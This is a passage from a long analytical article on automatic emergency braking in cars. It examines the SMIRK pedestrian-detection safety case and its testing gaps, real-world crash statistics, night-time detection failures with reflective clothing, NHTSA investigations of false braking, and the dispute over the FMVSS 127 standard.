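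The anomaly detector wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians, all within 50 m. Of these additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The data contain roughly 29,000 images of the worker at that range, so SMIRK missed about 9 percent of them, more than the 7 percent allowed for pedestrians overall. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately as the hardest group and found that SMIRK met the limits for them, but they did not analyse the worker separately.

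The three development figures all wore casual or office clothes, so the worker's clothing may have made him look anomalous. This is a serious weakness because people in work clothes are quite likely to be on foot on a rural road. After rejecting an object once, SMIRK also keeps treating it as an anomaly, so one rejected image could prevent braking for the rest of the approach. The safety case relies on the driver to brake in that situation.

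The false-positive rate is hard to interpret because it depends on what the test set contains. About 97 percent of the images in the internal test data show a pedestrian, and only 1,000 of the 139,526 images come from the cone and sphere scenarios. The slice-by-slice results imply that these 1,000 images produced 688 of the network's 711 false positives across all distances, so the network alone mistook a cone or sphere for a pedestrian in about two-thirds of those images. Adding more pedestrian images would have lowered the false-positive rate without improving the network.

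The anomaly detector rejected every shape, so the remaining false positives were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would be right. They count as errors because Borg and colleagues accept a detection only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. The share of harmless objects that make the car brake would be a more useful measure of false braking. That share was zero in this data, but the data include only a few simple shapes.

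### Tests of the whole system

For the last stage, Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK in 38 simulated driving scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. They then repeated them all with random changes of up to 10 percent in the numerical settings. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It processed an image in 22 ms on average and never took more than 52 ms, within the 100 ms limit.

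The car nevertheless hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original scenarios. In one, the pedestrian was only 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. Both runs counted as passes because SMIRK only had to start braking.

Borg and colleagues do not fully explain the second collision. If the car had begun to brake at 8 m/s² after 0.2 s, it would have slowed to about 7 m/s before reaching the woman. The radar may have reported her late. The test would not have shown this, because it measured SMIRK's delay from the radar's first report of a time to collision under 4 s.

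The pedestrian scenarios also don't test for unnecessary braking. In all 25, the car would have hit the pedestrian if it hadn't braked. None includes a person who walks towards the road and stops at the edge, although the system could easily brake for such a person because it brakes fully 4 s before a predicted collision. In the earlier example, the last useful moment to brake from 20 m/s was 1.45 s before impact. The car often stopped far short of the pedestrian, in one scenario by 36 m.

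All the results apply to a very narrow operational design domain of single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who has to be upright. Real AEB systems also have to work among parked cars, at night and in rain, where many of the largest errors described in earlier sections occurred. The simulated background barely changes apart from moving clouds. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature and every shape has a simpler one, so the radar's task may also be easier than on a real road. Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority because ISO 21448 does not cover it.

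The written argument connects these results in a diagram of claims and evidence. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within the design domain. Narrower claims appear below it, such as the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data, and each one links to evidence such as a test report. The diagram also states the assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct, so if "start to brake" is an inadequate requirement, the argument fails even if the network performs well.

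### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in each encounter with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives a one-sided 95 percent limit. Cleaveland and colleagues used intervals that left 2.5 percent on each side, so their upper limits on the failure rate were slightly higher.

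After 38 encounters without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 7.6 percent. A system that failed in one encounter out of 13 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 38. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and showing that a car brakes falsely less than once every 100,000 km would require about 300,000 km without any false braking.

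SMIRK's tests do not support even the limit of 7.6 percent. The formula assumes no failures, but the tests had at least one if a collision counts as a failure. It also requires a random sample of the encounters the car will have in use, but Borg and colleagues designed the 38 scenarios. They chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of appearance, starting position, distance, speed and direction, aiming to include every pair of values at least once. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it does not show how often they would happen.

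The coverage is also less complete than reported. Six appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it is the one in which the car hit her at almost full speed.

The verification data contain about 203,000 images of pedestrians but only three human figures, so the images are not independent. For estimating how SMIRK would respond to people who look different, the effective sample size is closer to 3 than to 203,000. Even a perfect result on three randomly chosen figures would be compatible with failure on 63 percent of all appearances. Testing more figures would therefore provide more evidence about new pedestrians than recording more images of the same three.

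### What companies report

A clean safety record also applies only to the software version that produced it, and carmakers change their software often. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. The companies included Volvo, Scania and the suppliers Aptiv and Zenseact. They conclude that developers update software faster than they can revalidate it, so specifications and safety evidence fall behind the system. New sensors create similar problems because engineers must recalibrate the software that combines sensor data, and they may postpone this work.

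These pressures are plausible, but the study does not show how often carmakers release software with outdated evidence. The quotation that introduces the problem of updates is only about how the same hardware can behave differently with new software. Saeeda and Abraham infer the link to delayed validation from the interviews as a whole. The interviews covered perception for automated driving in general, and an AEB system that changes less often may have a smaller backlog.

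The interviewees described different ways of judging accuracy. One at Volvo said that engineers calculate it for all the scenarios and use the worst result. A machine-learning engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise said that a new version may do worse in some respects if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. For SMIRK, the first approach would have drawn attention to the construction worker. Under the second, a developer could accept missing the worker more often in exchange for fewer false detections of cones. This trade-off might be reasonable, but the safety case should state and defend it.

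Another interviewee said that risk analyses give different scores as tools and methods change. An engineering manager at Aptiv said that countries are adapting the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, so one system may need different evidence in each market. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue validation work and updating the safety case whenever developers retrain the network.

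Outsiders can seldom check whether companies do this. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To publish the SMIRK safety case, the project had to remove most of the information about which partner contributed what. Companies are unlikely to be more open about the safety cases for cars they sell than they were about a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator.

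### Selective evidence and outside review

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage people to select evidence. Someone arguing that a system is safe has a reason to look for supporting results and to choose limits that the system can meet. Defenders reply that every project involves such choices, and that a written argument at least lets others review them.

The SMIRK case gives some support to the criticism. The limit on missed sequences was looser in the results than in the requirement, the two collisions counted as passes, and the group chosen for closer analysis was not the one for which the anomaly detector performed worst. Each of these made the system look safer than it was, but they seem to be oversights rather than attempts to mislead, since Borg and colleagues published the figures that reveal them.

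The same case also supports the reply, since readers can find these problems only because the requirements, methods and detailed results are public. If Borg and colleagues had reported only that SMIRK identified 94.4 percent of pedestrians, nobody outside the project could have discovered the problem with the construction worker. Review also improved the case before publication, when the project's formal inspection of the requirements led to two new ones: the component must identify pedestrians regardless of their size, and regardless of their appearance.

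However, review does not reliably find what is missing. The inspectors came from the organisations that built SMIRK, and the conflicting limits of 1 and 3 percent remained in the published paper. UL 4600 addresses omissions with lists of topics to consider when writing a safety case. But UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Companies can also assess their own conformity to UL 4600, alongside an independent assessment.

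The criticism is therefore strongest when a company writes its own case, sets its own limits and shows the evidence to nobody else. The company could prevent some of the problems by fixing the limits before testing, reporting results for each group of pedestrians and giving independent reviewers access to the data. A separate test of SMIRK's appearance requirement would probably have exposed its failures to detect the construction worker.

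## How production cars brake on test tracks and public roads

Carmakers seldom publish their safety cases, but researchers can use police crash records to compare cars with and without AEB. The largest such comparison is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between eleven carmakers and US government bodies including NHTSA. Nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and the non-profit MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 US states for 2016 to 2023.

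Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as comparable cars without it. The benefit for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles was much smaller.

| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval | Crashes by equipped cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 |
| Same, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 |
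| Same, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% | 4,173 |
| Same, moderate or worse injury | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% | 3,077 |
| Same, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% | 1,268 |

The 55.3 percent figure mostly reflects crashes that the police classed as causing minor injuries, which made up nearly nine-tenths of the crashes it covers. The reduction was smaller for serious and fatal crashes, even though it also counts crashes that AEB made minor instead of serious. PARTS suggests that many of these serious and fatal crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle.

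Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so drivers who heard the warning and braked must have prevented some of the crashes. The 49 percent therefore measures the combined effect of the warning and automatic braking.

Newer cars did somewhat better, with AEB reducing all rear-end crashes by 51.6 percent in model years 2021–2023, compared with 45.5 percent in 2015–2017. An earlier analysis of the same data, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found nearly the same rise. The crashes that AEB failed to prevent therefore fell by about 11 percent, which is modest for a period in which perception networks changed so much.

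### How the comparison works and what can bias it

Police reports do not show how far each car travels, and owners of newer, better-equipped cars may drive more or less than other people. PARTS therefore used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It counts how often other vehicles hit a group of cars from behind, and treats that number as a measure of how much time the group spends in traffic. Let S be the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead and C the number that another vehicle hit from behind, with subscript 1 for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without. Then

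odds ratio = (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times another vehicle hits them. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead only 509 times for every 1,000 times they are hit, the odds ratio is 0.509 and effectiveness is 49.1 percent. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

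The method assumes that AEB does not affect how often other vehicles hit a car from behind. But sudden braking, whether needed or not, gives the driver behind less time to react. If AEB made such crashes 5 percent more common, the true odds ratio would be 0.509 × 1.05 = 0.534, and the true reduction 46.6 percent. That lies outside the interval in the table, which accounts only for chance variation. PARTS reports that comparisons based on actual mileage support the assumption, so the effect is probably small. But the method can't measure the harm from false braking, because it counts the resulting crashes as ordinary exposure to traffic.

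The effect of AEB is also harder to estimate in the newest cars, because few are left without it for comparison. PARTS measured how the crash odds of cars without AEB changed from model year 2015 to 2019, and assumed that the trend continued. If those odds fell by 2 percent a year, a 2023 car without AEB would have 0.98⁴ = 0.922 times the odds of a 2019 car without it. If 2023 cars with AEB had 0.45 times the odds of unequipped 2019 cars, AEB would account for a ratio of 0.45/0.922 = 0.488, or a reduction of 51 percent instead of 55. If other safety features improved faster after 2019, this method would overstate the effect of AEB.

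Some biases probably make AEB look less effective than it is. For example, the records show whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off. The percentages can also count a crash as prevented when AEB only made it so minor that nobody reported it to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, measured exposure differently. It counted how often pickup trucks hit other vehicles from behind per registered vehicle per year, in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. AEB cut this rate by 43 percent, according to F&I Magazine. False braking cannot inflate this figure in the same way, although registrations do not measure distance driven. PARTS found that AEB was less effective in full-size pickups than in most other vehicles, which is consistent with the IIHS result. Both studies cover only US roads, and the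 percentages may differ in European or Japanese traffic.

### Darkness, rain and other weak points

PARTS found that AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in darkness, at dawn and dusk, in bad weather, on roads that were not dry and on bends. One would expect this pattern if perception networks lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, as they did in the laboratory studies described earlier, but there are other explanations.

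On a wet road, AEB can fail to prevent a collision even with perfect perception. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in 25 m on a dry road if it brakes at 8 m/s². If a wet surface allows only 5 m/s², the same car hits a stopped vehicle 25 m ahead at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12 m/s. At night, the camera image changes, and drivers are also more often tired or drunk.

AEB was also less effective for male drivers, older drivers and fleet vehicles. The driver's sex does not affect what the camera detects, so differences in speed, following distance or choice of road must be able to change the benefit considerably. In the earlier PARTS analysis, equipped vehicles had about 4 percent fewer rear-end crashes for every 1,000 pounds (454 kg) less they weighed. Differences in who drives heavy vehicles could contribute to this, as could tyres, brakes and camera height.

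For serious and fatal crashes, the main analysis found no condition that changed the benefit, but according to an appendix, AEB was less effective in the dark. With only 1,064 such crashes by equipped cars, the data may be too sparse to settle the question.

The evidence on darkness is stronger for pedestrians. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. PARTS found no significant difference between day and night, but its sample was small. Its overall estimate of 8.5 percent is much lower than the IIHS figure, though the two studies used different cars and methods. The PARTS method may also suit pedestrian crashes less well, because how often a car is hit from behind is a poor guide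 to how many pedestrians it meets.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

A track test can hold the car, speed and road surface constant while changing only the sensors' input. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h as an adult-sized mannequin crossed the road. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips placed like those on road workers' clothing.

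The Honda and the Mazda hit the mannequin when it wore reflective strips, and the Honda also hit it when it wore the reflective jacket (Planetizen, 2025). The Subaru stopped in most tests. One car did not slow down at all for reflective clothing, according to road.cc. Some systems did worse with reflective strips than with plain black clothes (carsales), so clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see made them harder for those systems to detect.

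The fault probably lay in how these cars obtained or used their camera images. Limited braking does not explain the results, since at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) a car with a 0.2 s delay and 8 m/s² of braking needs 10 m to stop, which is well within the range of its headlights. Radar is also an unlikely cause, because reflective strips should make little difference to it.

Distribution shift is a plausible explanation, since training images may contain few people who appear at night as bright bands. SMIRK's anomaly detector had a similar problem when it rejected many images of a construction worker. But the strips might instead have dazzled the camera, so that the image lacked the detail the network needed. The software might also have detected the mannequin, but with too little confidence to trigger braking. The test does not distinguish between these possibilities, and three car models from one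 year cannot represent all cars.

Newer cars may do better because carmakers have been responding to ratings that emphasise performance at night. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) states that many current models far exceed the low standard in the industry's voluntary commitment, and that a newer IIHS test uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets as well as a car.

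### False braking in NHTSA's files

NHTSA opens a defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency can seek a recall, as AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* explains. The table shows five investigations into sudden braking with nothing in the vehicle's way. The Tesla case concerns cruise control and related functions rather than AEB, and the Daimler case concerns heavy trucks.

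| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 1,000 | Crashes | Incidents with injuries | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V 2017–22, Accord 2018–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis opened April 2024 |
| Honda Insight 2019–22, Passport 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | 1 | 4 | Engineering analysis opened December 2024 |
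| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| Daimler trucks 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | 13 | Engineering analysis opened October 2025 |

The number of reports depends heavily on who collects them. Nearly all of the Tesla reports came from Tesla's own records, while only 1,182 owners complained to NHTSA. In the largest Honda case, NHTSA counted 1,294 consumer complaints, while CBT News's total of 2,876 probably includes reports from Honda. These totals therefore do not establish that Teslas brake falsely 37 times as often as Hondas.

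Honda and Volkswagen both told NHTSA that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. NHTSA nevertheless upgraded both cases. The Volkswagen investigation at first covered both the 2018 and 2019 Atlas, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 264 reports for 156,376 cars from the two years. Subtracting the 2019 cars leaves 77 reports for 55,310 cars from 2018, or 1.4 per 1,000, compared with 1.9 per 1,000 for 2019. In its notice opening the next stage, NHTSA states that the 2019 Atlas had the highest report rate among comparable Volkswagens. A copy of the case file on the CarComplaints website, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, lists the investigation as pending, with no recall yet.

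In July 2026, Honda began a software update for the 2017–19 CR-V and the 2018–20 Accord. In the first version of its *Product Update* (2026), American Honda told dealers that "software programming issues" might cause unexpected deceleration. In a second version, issued a week later, it dropped that explanation and said the update was meant to "enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows down, or by how much. It also said there that the update covers AEB, adaptive cruise control and a system that keeps the car from leaving the road. In a notice to dealers, American Honda (2026) said it expected to start informing owners in late August.

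Owners of the same models had also sued Honda. According to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*, the company admitted in court that the system was not flawless but argued that imperfection alone is not a legal defect. Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reports that a jury decided in Honda's favour. The verdict does not show how often the cars braked falsely or why.

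Mazda did recall 9,914 CX-90s from 2024. The recall notice, *Mazda North American Operations*, gives the cause as the braking system "falsely detecting certain objects" and the remedy as new software. This is more specific than either of Honda's explanations, but it does not identify the sensor or software component that caused the false detections.

Reported crashes from false braking are few compared with the crashes that AEB prevents. In the PARTS data, equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead 115,223 times. If the odds ratio of 0.509 is right, there would have been about 226,000 such crashes without AEB, so AEB and its warnings prevented roughly 111,000 in those 16 states. The three investigations of AEB in cars list 51 crashes between them. Even if only one false-braking crash in 100 was reported to NHTSA or the carmaker, the total would be about 5,100. The comparison is rough because the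 two sets of figures cover different cars and periods, and it does not justify avoidable false braking.

### The Tesla case and the change of sensors

The Tesla investigation provides the most detail about a possible cause. NHTSA had received 314 complaints when it opened the case in February 2022 and 758 when it wrote to Tesla that May (NHTSA, 2022). Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 s at motorway speed. The deceleration therefore ranged from 1.5 m/s², which is mild, to 8.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Many drivers said the braking happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road.

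NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from combined radar and camera sensing to cameras alone. Without radar as a check, the cars may have braked when the cameras mistook shadows for obstacles, but the new software that accompanied the switch could also explain the behaviour. NHTSA also found that complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, and such publicity can increase complaints even when the cars have not changed.

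In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it had identified no collisions and judged the hazard to drivers to be low, but said that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

If the cameras did mistake shadows for obstacles, distribution shift would not be the obvious reason, because sunshine and shadows are common on American roads and presumably in Tesla's training data. A network can also make mistakes in familiar conditions, and removing the radar may have exposed mistakes that the combined camera and radar system used to reject.

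### What it would take to identify the cause

Sudden braking can have several causes. The network may detect an obstacle that does not exist, or the radar may pick up an echo from a metal plate. The fusion software may assign a roadside sign's radar echo to a car in the image. The car may measure a parked vehicle correctly but wrongly predict a collision with it, as in Honda's example of a bend. Or every component may work as intended in a system that engineers designed to brake early.

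Daimler offered four AEB systems on its trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) found that three of them, all versions of Detroit Assurance, failed at similar rates, while trucks of the same models and years with the fourth, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate. The difference probably comes from the braking system rather than the truck, although operators who chose OnGuard may use different routes. OnGuard may brake falsely less often because it perceives the road better, or only because it waits longer before braking, in which case it would also prevent fewer collisions.

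The remedies are just as hard to interpret. Honda's update changes when the car slows down, but owners could not tell whether it uses a better network or only a higher threshold for braking. A higher threshold would reduce complaints but might make the car fail to brake more often when it should.

NHTSA did name the component in one case, which involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving software rather than AEB. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system. That is a failure of a runtime monitor, although the cameras lost visibility first.

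Better crash statistics could separate some causes. Police record weather and road conditions separately, but PARTS tested each factor on its own and acknowledges that such factors overlap. Analysing them together would let researchers compare dry and wet roads under a clear sky, which would mainly show the effect of reduced grip. Comparing wet roads under a clear sky with wet roads in rain would show more of the effect on the sensors. Researchers would also need to know whether AEB was switched on, which software version the car had, and whether it used a camera alone or a camera with radar. PARTS had no data on whether AEB was switched on and did not account for sensor type.

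Identifying which component failed in a particular event requires the car's own logs. These would need to include the camera images, the network's detections and distances, the radar echoes, the fused list of objects, the predicted path, the braking threshold and the brake command, all accurately timestamped. If the network detected a vehicle where the image shows only a shadow, the network was wrong. If it detected nothing and the car braked for a radar echo, the fault was in the radar or the fusion software. If the objects and the path were both correct and the car still braked 4 s before a predicted collision, the cause was the threshold.

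Missed braking is harder to study because there may be no brake command to trigger a recording. But after a crash, investigators can calculate the true distances backward from the impact. If a car was travelling at a steady 20 m/s before it hit a stopped vehicle, it was 30 m away 1.5 s before impact. If the logged estimate at that moment was 40 m, the network overestimated the distance by 10 m.

To attribute a proven network error to distribution shift, investigators would also need the training data to check whether scenes like the one in the log were rare or missing. They would then have to show that the network makes more errors in such scenes than in familiar ones. The most convincing test would be to retrain the same network with more of these scenes, leave the sensors and thresholds unchanged, and replay the recorded drives. If this removed the errors, and retraining with the same number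 of ordinary scenes did not, a gap in the training data would be the likely cause.

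## What regulators and rating bodies require

Regulators mostly judge the whole car by its behaviour and leave the perception software to the manufacturer. The main American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It requires that the car not touch the target. Replying that November to carmakers' petitions for changes, NHTSA (2024) explained that the standard does not specify when the car must brake or how hard. The car can use a camera, a radar or both, and a neural network needs no special approval.

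### The American standard

FMVSS 127 requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h (90 mph). For pedestrians the upper limit is 73 km/h (45 mph). At the top of these ranges the system has to brake, but it does not have to prevent the collision. The requirement to avoid contact applies on a test track, at lower speeds:

| Target | Driver | Car's speed | Light |
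|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | Does not brake | 10–80 km/h | Day |
| Stopped car | Brakes too gently | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | Does not brake | 40–80 km/h | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | Brakes too gently | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Car that brakes, 12–40 m ahead | Either | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | Does not brake | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | Does not brake | 10–50 km/h | Day |
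| Adult standing in the lane | Does not brake | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane | Does not brake | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The often-quoted limit of 62 mph (100 km/h) applies only when the driver also brakes. In those tests, a robot presses the pedal too gently to stop the car, and the system must supply the remaining braking force. If the driver does not brake, the limit is 50 mph (80 km/h).

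These speeds require accurate perception at long range. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 31 m from 80 km/h and 48 m from 100 km/h. In the earlier example of a camera that estimates distance from a car's width, a one-pixel error at 50 m made the estimate 1.4 m too long. A car that braked 1.4 m too late would hit the target at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) and fail the test.

The dark tests are also demanding because the only light comes from the car's own headlights. The standard defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, which is at least 10,000 times dimmer.

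Two further tests check for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over the steel plate described earlier in one test and between the parked cars in the other, and the system may not add more than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) of braking. The mildest braking in the Tesla complaints, at 1.5 m/s², would be within this limit.

The standard's malfunction rule is the closest it comes to requiring a runtime monitor. The system must detect any malfunction that takes it below the required performance, including one caused only by a blocked sensor, and light a warning lamp. It must also light the lamp if it reduces its own performance below the standard. The rule clearly covers mud on the camera, but it probably doesn't cover a network that overestimates distances in unfamiliar light, because nothing has broken and the software may have no sign that its estimates are wrong.

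### Whether cars can stop without contact

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, argued in its petition that NHTSA had not shown that ordinary cars could meet the contact-free requirement. In the agency's 2020 research, no car met every requirement. In its 2023 research, the best car hit the target in three of the five tests with a braking car ahead, at about 5 km/h or less, and avoided contact in all the other tests. One car, presumably a different one, avoided contact in every run of a very demanding version of the braking-car test, with both cars travelling at 80 km/h and 12 m apart.

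For each test, at least one car could pass, but no car passed all the tests every time. NHTSA considered this enough to justify the standard because the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. It added that the best-performing car cost less than the average car on the market. Carmakers had designed the tested cars to meet only a much weaker voluntary commitment. The Alliance saw this as a reason to disregard the results, but NHTSA concluded that cars built for the new standard should do better.

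Results from IIHS partly support the agency's optimism. Between model years 2023 and 2024, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 to 56 percent. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 100 km/h takes about twice the distance of stopping from 70 km/h.

The Alliance also objected that NHTSA's 2023 research had tested the braking-car scenario only with a gap of 12 m, although the standard allows any gap up to 40 m. Here the arithmetic favours NHTSA, which replied that longer gaps are generally easier. Suppose both cars travel at speed v with a gap G, the car ahead brakes at b, and the car behind brakes at a after a delay t. While both are still moving, the smallest gap that avoids contact is

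G = ½bt² × a/(a − b)

If the car ahead brakes at b = 4.9 m/s² (0.5 g) and the second car at a = 8 m/s², the second car can start braking up to 1.4 s after the first and still avoid a collision with a 12 m gap. With a 40 m gap at 80 km/h, the car ahead stops first, so the allowable delay depends on the two cars' stopping distances and is 2.7 s.

Carmakers also asked NHTSA to pass a car that avoided contact in, for example, at least five of seven runs. A car that fails one run in ten would pass such a test 97 percent of the time, but would avoid contact in all seven runs only 48 percent of the time. NHTSA refused, so a single collision can show that a car does not comply.

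Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to reduce false braking. A car that starts braking a distance e too late, with deceleration a, hits the obstacle at speed u = √(2ae). An impact at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) therefore corresponds to braking 0.48 m too late, and one at 5 km/h to 0.12 m. A half-metre allowance would have turned the best car's failures into passes, but it would hardly change how early a system has to brake from 80 km/h. It would therefore make compliance easier but do much less to reduce false braking.

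Variation in brake timing also makes a larger margin necessary. The Alliance pointed out that the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 s in tests of three cars at 16 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car covers 1.7 m in 0.15 s, so a car designed to stop just short of the target would hit it at about 19 km/h if it braked that late. A carmaker has to reduce this variation or have the system brake earlier on every approach. NHTSA replied that controlling variation between cars is the manufacturer's responsibility, as it is under every other safety standard.

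NHTSA argues against allowing low-speed contact mainly because of the risk to pedestrians. It estimated that even at impact speeds below 5 mph, a pedestrian has a 75 percent chance of a minor injury and a 1 percent chance of a serious or worse injury. It also estimated that allowing contact would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death each year. These losses come to $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the rule's benefits for pedestrians.

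The petitioners also argued that NHTSA implicitly accepts impacts below 10 km/h, because it does not require systems to operate at those speeds. The agency answered that starting to brake at 8 km/h differs from still moving at 8 km/h after braking has begun. Drivers have more time to react at low speeds, and systems can struggle in crowded car parks.

### Whether the standard would increase false braking

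The carmakers' second objection, described earlier, was that avoiding all contact would cause more false braking. Toyota argued that better software can allow for bends and parked cars but cannot determine what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often change course to avoid a collision themselves.

In the Alliance's simulation of a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction, the car had to respond within 0.35 s to avoid contact. A camera running at 20 frames a second records seven images in that time. If the response includes a 0.2 s brake delay, only three images are left for the decision, and a system that needs consistent detections in more than three would brake too late.

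The Alliance used the same simulation to argue that a human driver following the braking car could not react in time and would hit it. That could happen, but it is equally possible when the car brakes correctly for a real pedestrian. As NHTSA noted, the simulation does not show that false braking would become more frequent.

NHTSA's cost-benefit analysis assumed that false braking would be as common under the new standard as in existing cars, because the agency lacked the data to estimate a change. This assumption is weak because a carmaker could pass the tests by lowering the braking threshold of an existing detector, which would make false braking more common.

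However, the conclusion that the rule is worth its cost depends little on this assumption. NHTSA estimated benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra false braking would have to cancel about 94 percent of the benefits before the costs exceeded what remained. The comparison does not show whether a slightly weaker standard with less false braking would save more lives.

NHTSA and the Alliance also disagreed about who should deal with false braking. NHTSA prefers to investigate it as a possible defect, because the circumstances vary too much for a fixed test. The Alliance considered it unfair to order recalls for a side effect of meeting the standard, and compared false braking to early airbags, whose force could injure passengers. NHTSA replied that the original airbag rule made that force unavoidable, but FMVSS 127 does not require a car to brake when the road ahead is clear. NHTSA thought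 airbag inflators that burst because of poor engineering were a closer comparison.

NHTSA is right that false braking is not part of the required performance, but its preferred remedy is slow. The Honda and Volkswagen investigations described earlier began only after hundreds of complaints, have continued for years, and rely on owners to notice and report the problem.

### The proposed delay

NHTSA's reply of November 2024 made a few corrections and kept the deadline of September 2029. In January 2025, the Alliance challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. NHTSA moved the effective date of the corrections from January to March 2025. Later that year, it announced that it would propose delaying the rule itself by two years, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. The lawsuit has been on hold while the government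 reconsiders. In a March 2026 status report, the Department of Transportation told the court that carmakers would get "more time to achieve challenging aspects of the standard", as quoted in Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

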